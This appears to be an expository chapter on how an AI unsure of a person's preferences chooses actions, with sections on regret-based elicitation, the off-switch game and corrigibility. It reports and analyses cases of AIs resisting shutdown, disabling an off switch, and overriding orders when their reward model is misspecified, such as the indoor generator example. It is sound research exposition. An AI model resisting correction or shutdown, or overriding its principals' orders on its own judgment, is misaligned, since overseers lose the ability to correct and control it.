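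Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer regret to the worst case because it compares each policy with what was achievable under the same reward function. The worst-case rule selects the spa because the trek would be worth only 1 under $R_2$, without counting the 7 that she would lose under $R_1$. Regret also gives a guarantee that if the village's largest regret is 3, no other holiday could be better by more than 3, provided that one of the candidate reward functions is true. Regan and Boutilier also mention a compromise by Delage and Mannor, which judges a policy by the value it reaches with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This can be less pessimistic than the worst case, but it needs a prior and doesn't limit the possible loss.

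The village is not the best holiday under either reward function. If the woman has one definite preference, booking the village makes sense only as a hedge, because the helper is certain to be choosing something she would not have chosen. But if her preferences are incomplete and she values both walking and quiet, the village may be what she would choose. It has the highest weighted total if she puts between 33% and 40% of the weight on $R_1$ and the rest on $R_2$.

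Now suppose the helper can ask her which reward function is right, but asking reduces the payoff by 1. Depending on her answer, it would book the trek for a payoff of 11 or the spa for a payoff of 4. The average rises to 7.5 and the largest regret falls to 1, so asking is the best choice by both the average and regret rules. The worst-case rule still favours the spa, which guarantees 5, because asking could leave her with 4. For her answer, a helper that averages would give up as much as 2 in payoff, one that minimises regret would give up as much as 3, and one that considers only the worst case would give up nothing.

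### Behaviour does not fix the units

All these comparisons assume that a payoff of 5 means the same under both reward functions. Multiplying every payoff under $R_2$ by 10 doesn't change which holidays she prefers if $R_2$ is true, but it changes the choice under all three rules.

| Holiday | Under $R_1$ | Under $10R_2$ | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain trek | 12 | 10 | 11 | **10** | 40 |
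| Hill village | 9 | 30 | 19.5 | 9 | 20 |
| Spa | 5 | 50 | **27.5** | 5 | **7** |

The average and the regret rule now select the spa, and the worst-case rule selects the trek.

Her past trips may not show which table is right. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) points out that a Boltzmann-rational person's choices reveal her rewards only relative to the noise in her choices. This is harmless with a single reward function. But if one candidate describes her as a careful chooser with mild preferences and another as a careless chooser with strong ones, the choice between the candidates can depend on the noise level in each.

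Averaging over candidate reward functions can go wrong even when they all share the same noise level. Milli and colleagues show that the assumed noise level doesn't affect what an AI does if it acts on the single best-fitting reward function, but may affect it if the AI averages under a prior. The prior has its own scale, so the assumed noise level determines how much weight the data get relative to the prior.

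The worst-case rule also depends on the zero point of each reward function, which can never be inferred from choices. If we add 10 to every payoff under $R_2$ in the original table, the worst cases become 11 for the trek, 9 for the village and 5 for the spa, so the rule switches from the spa to the trek. The other two rules still select the trek and the village. Only the rule of acting where all candidates agree is unaffected by both kinds of change.

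The helper therefore has to choose a common scale. An obvious choice is to set the worst holiday to 0 and the best to 1 under each reward function. The village then scores 0.57 and 0.5, and all three rules select it. But this scale depends on which holidays are on offer. Suppose the brochure also lists a festival worth 5 under $R_1$ and −95 under $R_2$. No sensible helper would book it, but adding it widens the range of $R_2$ so much that the rescaled differences between the other holidays almost disappear under $R_2$, and all three rules switch to the trek.

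Choosing a scale for the candidate reward functions means deciding how much being wrong about one matters compared with being wrong about another. For a single person with a definite preference, further evidence such as how much she would pay for each holiday could help. But the analyst would have to assume that money is worth the same to her under both reward functions.

### Why the menu matters for regret

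Even with a fixed scale, regret depends on the available options. If the spa closes, the best payoff under $R_2$ falls from 5 to 3. The largest regret is then 2 for the trek and 3 for the village, so a helper that minimises the largest regret switches from the village to the trek, although the payoffs of both are unchanged. A travel company that wanted to sell treks could exploit this by withdrawing the spa.

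The rule's choices between pairs can even form a cycle. Suppose three reward functions give option A rewards of 0, 1 and 2, option B rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and option C rewards of 2, 0 and 1. Choosing A over B risks a regret of up to 1, while choosing B risks up to 2, so the rule selects A. For the same reason, it selects B over C and C over A.

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) study a related family of rules, in which the value of a decision depends partly on what the alternatives would have brought. They show that these rules can violate transitivity if we look only at the outcomes people actually get. If the description of an outcome also includes what would have happened otherwise, the preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. Getting the village when the spa was available is then a different outcome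 from getting it when the spa was closed. This distinction may be reasonable for someone who would be annoyed to have missed the spa, but a helper has less reason to make it when acting for someone who cares only about her holiday.

### Asking only what affects the choice

Regan and Boutilier use regret to decide what to ask as well as what to do. Their method starts with upper and lower limits on the reward for each action in each situation. An algorithm first finds the policy with the least maximal regret over a short list of reward functions. It then searches the whole set for the reward function under which that policy loses most compared with the best alternative, adds it to the list and solves the problem again. It stops when the search finds no reward function that causes a greater loss than those already on the list.

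If the remaining regret is too large, the program asks the user whether a particular reward is above the midpoint of its range. Users may find such questions hard to answer in numbers, so the program can instead ask them to choose between an outcome and a gamble. Each answer halves one range. A simple strategy is to ask about the widest range. Regan and Boutilier's preferred strategy also considers how often the action that earns the reward comes up, either under the current recommendation or under the policy that would beat it by the most. Asking about a reward that affects neither policy can't reduce the regret, however uncertain the reward is.

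Both strategies were tested on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. The preferred strategy found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It found a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50, though proving that it was nearly optimal took more. By the end, the total width of the ranges was still 68% of its starting value. Asking about the widest ranges taught the program much more about the user, reducing the total to 16%, but lowered the regret more slowly.

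In a more realistic test, the program had to divide computing resources between two servers as demand for each changed. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the 900 combinations of situation and action. When the program planned for the worst case instead, its questions covered 68% of the combinations and led to worse policies.

These results show how much a helper can leave unknown, but the simulated users always answered correctly. Real people may confuse an action's immediate reward with its long-run value, a problem that Regan and Boutilier acknowledge but do not address. A wrong answer could remove the true reward function from the set, and the guarantee about regret would then be false.

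The computation is also demanding. Regan and Boutilier could find the exact solution only for small problems, though an approximation had an average error well under 10%. Averaging under a prior is no easier in general. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a proof that it is PSPACE-complete to choose the best action for an assistant that can see a person's actions but not their goal, even when the effects of every action are certain. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and they probably take an impractical amount of time in the worst case. But the worst case may be rare. The same paper describes AssistanceZero, a 2025 system that helped effectively in Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

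### Why an uncertain AI has a reason to defer

An AI that is unsure what a person wants can learn from being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI considering an action worth $U$ to a person. It doesn't know $U$, which may be negative. The AI can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to press the off switch.

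Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that $U$ is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person knows what she wants and never makes a mistake, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 6 on average. The AI, which has no wish to survive or to obey, waits because her decision gives it information about $U$.

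In general, let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person lets the AI go ahead. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if the person is rational. It is positive if the AI thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. If the AI is certain about $U$, it has nothing to learn from her, so it gains nothing by waiting.

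The result is different when the person makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability $e$ in the example, waiting is worth $6-10e$, which is more than 2 only if $e$ is below 40%. If the AI were 99% sure that the action was good, it would wait only if her error rate was below 1%. When the stakes are equal, as they are here, the AI should defer only if the person is less likely than the AI to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think an AI is sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

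They derive a formula for an AI whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $C$ is the event that the person overrules what the AI would have done by itself, and $\pi'(U)$ measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as it becomes better for her. The last term is what the AI would lose if she pressed the switch at random. Waiting is worthwhile if the AI is uncertain enough, and her decisions depend enough on $U$, to make up for this loss. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) extends this analysis to any belief and any kind of irrationality, and shows that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

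In Benavoli and colleagues' version, the AI learns what the person wants from her choices. They simulated 1,000 people who each made 30 comparisons with some errors. An AI that kept only a single best estimate of a person's preferences never deferred, but AIs that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they calculated it only roughly. In a version with incomplete preferences, deferring to a rational person is never worse on every count than acting alone, as long as she can say when two options are incomparable. If she is forced to choose, her changing answers look like mistakes, and an AI that is certain about her preferences has no reason to defer to her.

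If asking the person lowers the AI's payoff, the AI has less incentive to defer to her. An AI that is certain what she wants will then never defer, even if she makes no mistakes. An uncertain AI will defer only if her decision is worth more than the payoff it loses by asking. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to supervise an AI should not penalise it for contacting them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the off switch is the only source of information in their game. If the AI had another, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

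### When the true preference is outside the set

The argument for deference assumes that the AI's beliefs include the truth. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to heat a house by running a petrol generator indoors, and none of its candidate reward functions accounts for air quality. Half of them assign the heat a value of 2 and half assign it 10, but because of the fumes the true value is −10. The AI is very uncertain about how good the action is, but every candidate implies that it is good. When the owner reaches for the switch, the AI can explain this only as a mistake. It expects acting at once to be worth 6, and waiting to be worth less if there is any chance that she will stop it.

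*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) extends a formal model to include this problem. The usual version assumes that the AI knows the correct formula for the person's reward but not the values of its parameters. Carey allows the formula itself to be wrong, as it would be if a programmer had left out the fumes. More uncertainty about the parameters can't help if no parameter values make the action bad.

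Milli and colleagues measured how much damage such omissions do. In their simulations, a person repeatedly ordered an AI to take one of ten actions, and the AI could obey or do what it thought she would prefer. If its model is right, an AI that averages correctly over the possible rewards does at least as well as one that always obeys, and better if she makes mistakes. But even such an AI obeys less as it learns more about her, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

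But when the AI's model lacked some of the features that the person cared about, the AI obeyed too rarely and could do worse than if it had obeyed every order. For example, if a car's model includes only speed and comfort, it gives no reason for a detour past a passenger's old school. The car will treat her instruction to take the detour as an error and stay on the main road.

Including features the person didn't care about had the opposite effect, making the AI obey more often than it needed to. It still did better than an AI that always obeyed, and eventually did as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a model with too many features. This doesn't guarantee that the model will include the right one, and the generator's designers would still have had to think of air quality or something closely related to it.

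Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the AI to notice that its model is missing something. The AI obeys the first ten orders, whatever they are. For each order, it finds the rewards that best fit that order alone and checks whether it would have followed the order given those rewards. If the model is adequate, it nearly always should have, because it has only one order to explain. If it often wouldn't have, the person is probably responding to something outside the model, and the AI goes back to obeying. In simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. But it can detect only orders that no reward function in the model can explain. If the owner usually gives orders about heating and lighting that make sense without considering fumes, the AI will pass the check and still run the generator.

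The AI and the person may also disagree about facts. If a driver brakes because she has seen ice, but the car's software represents the road as dry, her braking will seem irrational. Garber and colleagues raised this problem. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees fail when the AI and the person hold different beliefs, and leave the problem to future work.

Another response is to make the AI obey a shutdown command regardless of what it has inferred. The simplest way is to add a bonus for complying, but a fixed bonus may be too small. If complying is worth 100 and each unfinished task is worth 30, the AI will shut down when it has three tasks left but not when it has four. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every plan that earns it has the same infinite value, so the AI can't choose between them.

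Benavoli and colleagues propose a *lexicographic* rule, under which the AI first compares plans by whether they comply with the command and considers the value of the tasks only to break ties. No number of tasks can outweigh a shutdown command. The rule has to depend on what the person has said, since an AI that always preferred to be off would try to cause its own shutdown. *The Oversight Game* describes a similar framework by Nayebi (2025), which provably makes an AI accept correction without requiring it to be uncertain about preferences.

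This rule protects the off switch from errors in the inferred rewards, but it helps only if someone presses the switch in time. It also works best for commands with a clear meaning. Benavoli and colleagues point out that if "do not kill" had absolute priority, the AI might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They leave open how to build a lexicographic rule into a real system.

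### What caution costs

If designers respond to these failures by adding more candidates, the AI may have nothing it can safely do. Suppose each candidate is equally likely to favour either of two actions, independently of the others. Two candidates agree half the time, but ten agree only about one time in 500, so an AI that acts only when all ten agree would almost never act. If the set contains a reward function and its exact opposite, the candidates can agree only when that reward function scores the options equally.

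Too much uncertainty is also a problem for an AI that averages and defers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated an AI whose designer had made it more uncertain than the evidence justified. The AI was more willing to wait for the person's decision, but less useful to her, because it was worse at judging which action to propose. The loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence exactly, which a designer can't ensure without an accurate model of the person.

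Letting a person choose between two proposals does little to protect her if both are bad. If the AI has a thousand possible actions and no idea which she would like, she may run out of patience rejecting proposals before it finds a good one. It would be more useful to eliminate each action that is worse than some other action under every candidate preference, then show her the remaining actions if there are only a few.

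When the candidate preferences favour different actions, doing nothing also has consequences, and the candidates may differ on how good or bad those are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define switching off as worth exactly 0 in the off-switch game. But if a helper can't decide whether to buy a smoker cigarettes or nicotine patches and buys neither, the smoker may be spared a cigarette he would have regretted, or he may spend the evening in withdrawal. The records of his smoking can't establish whether buying neither is an acceptable default, so someone has to decide that.
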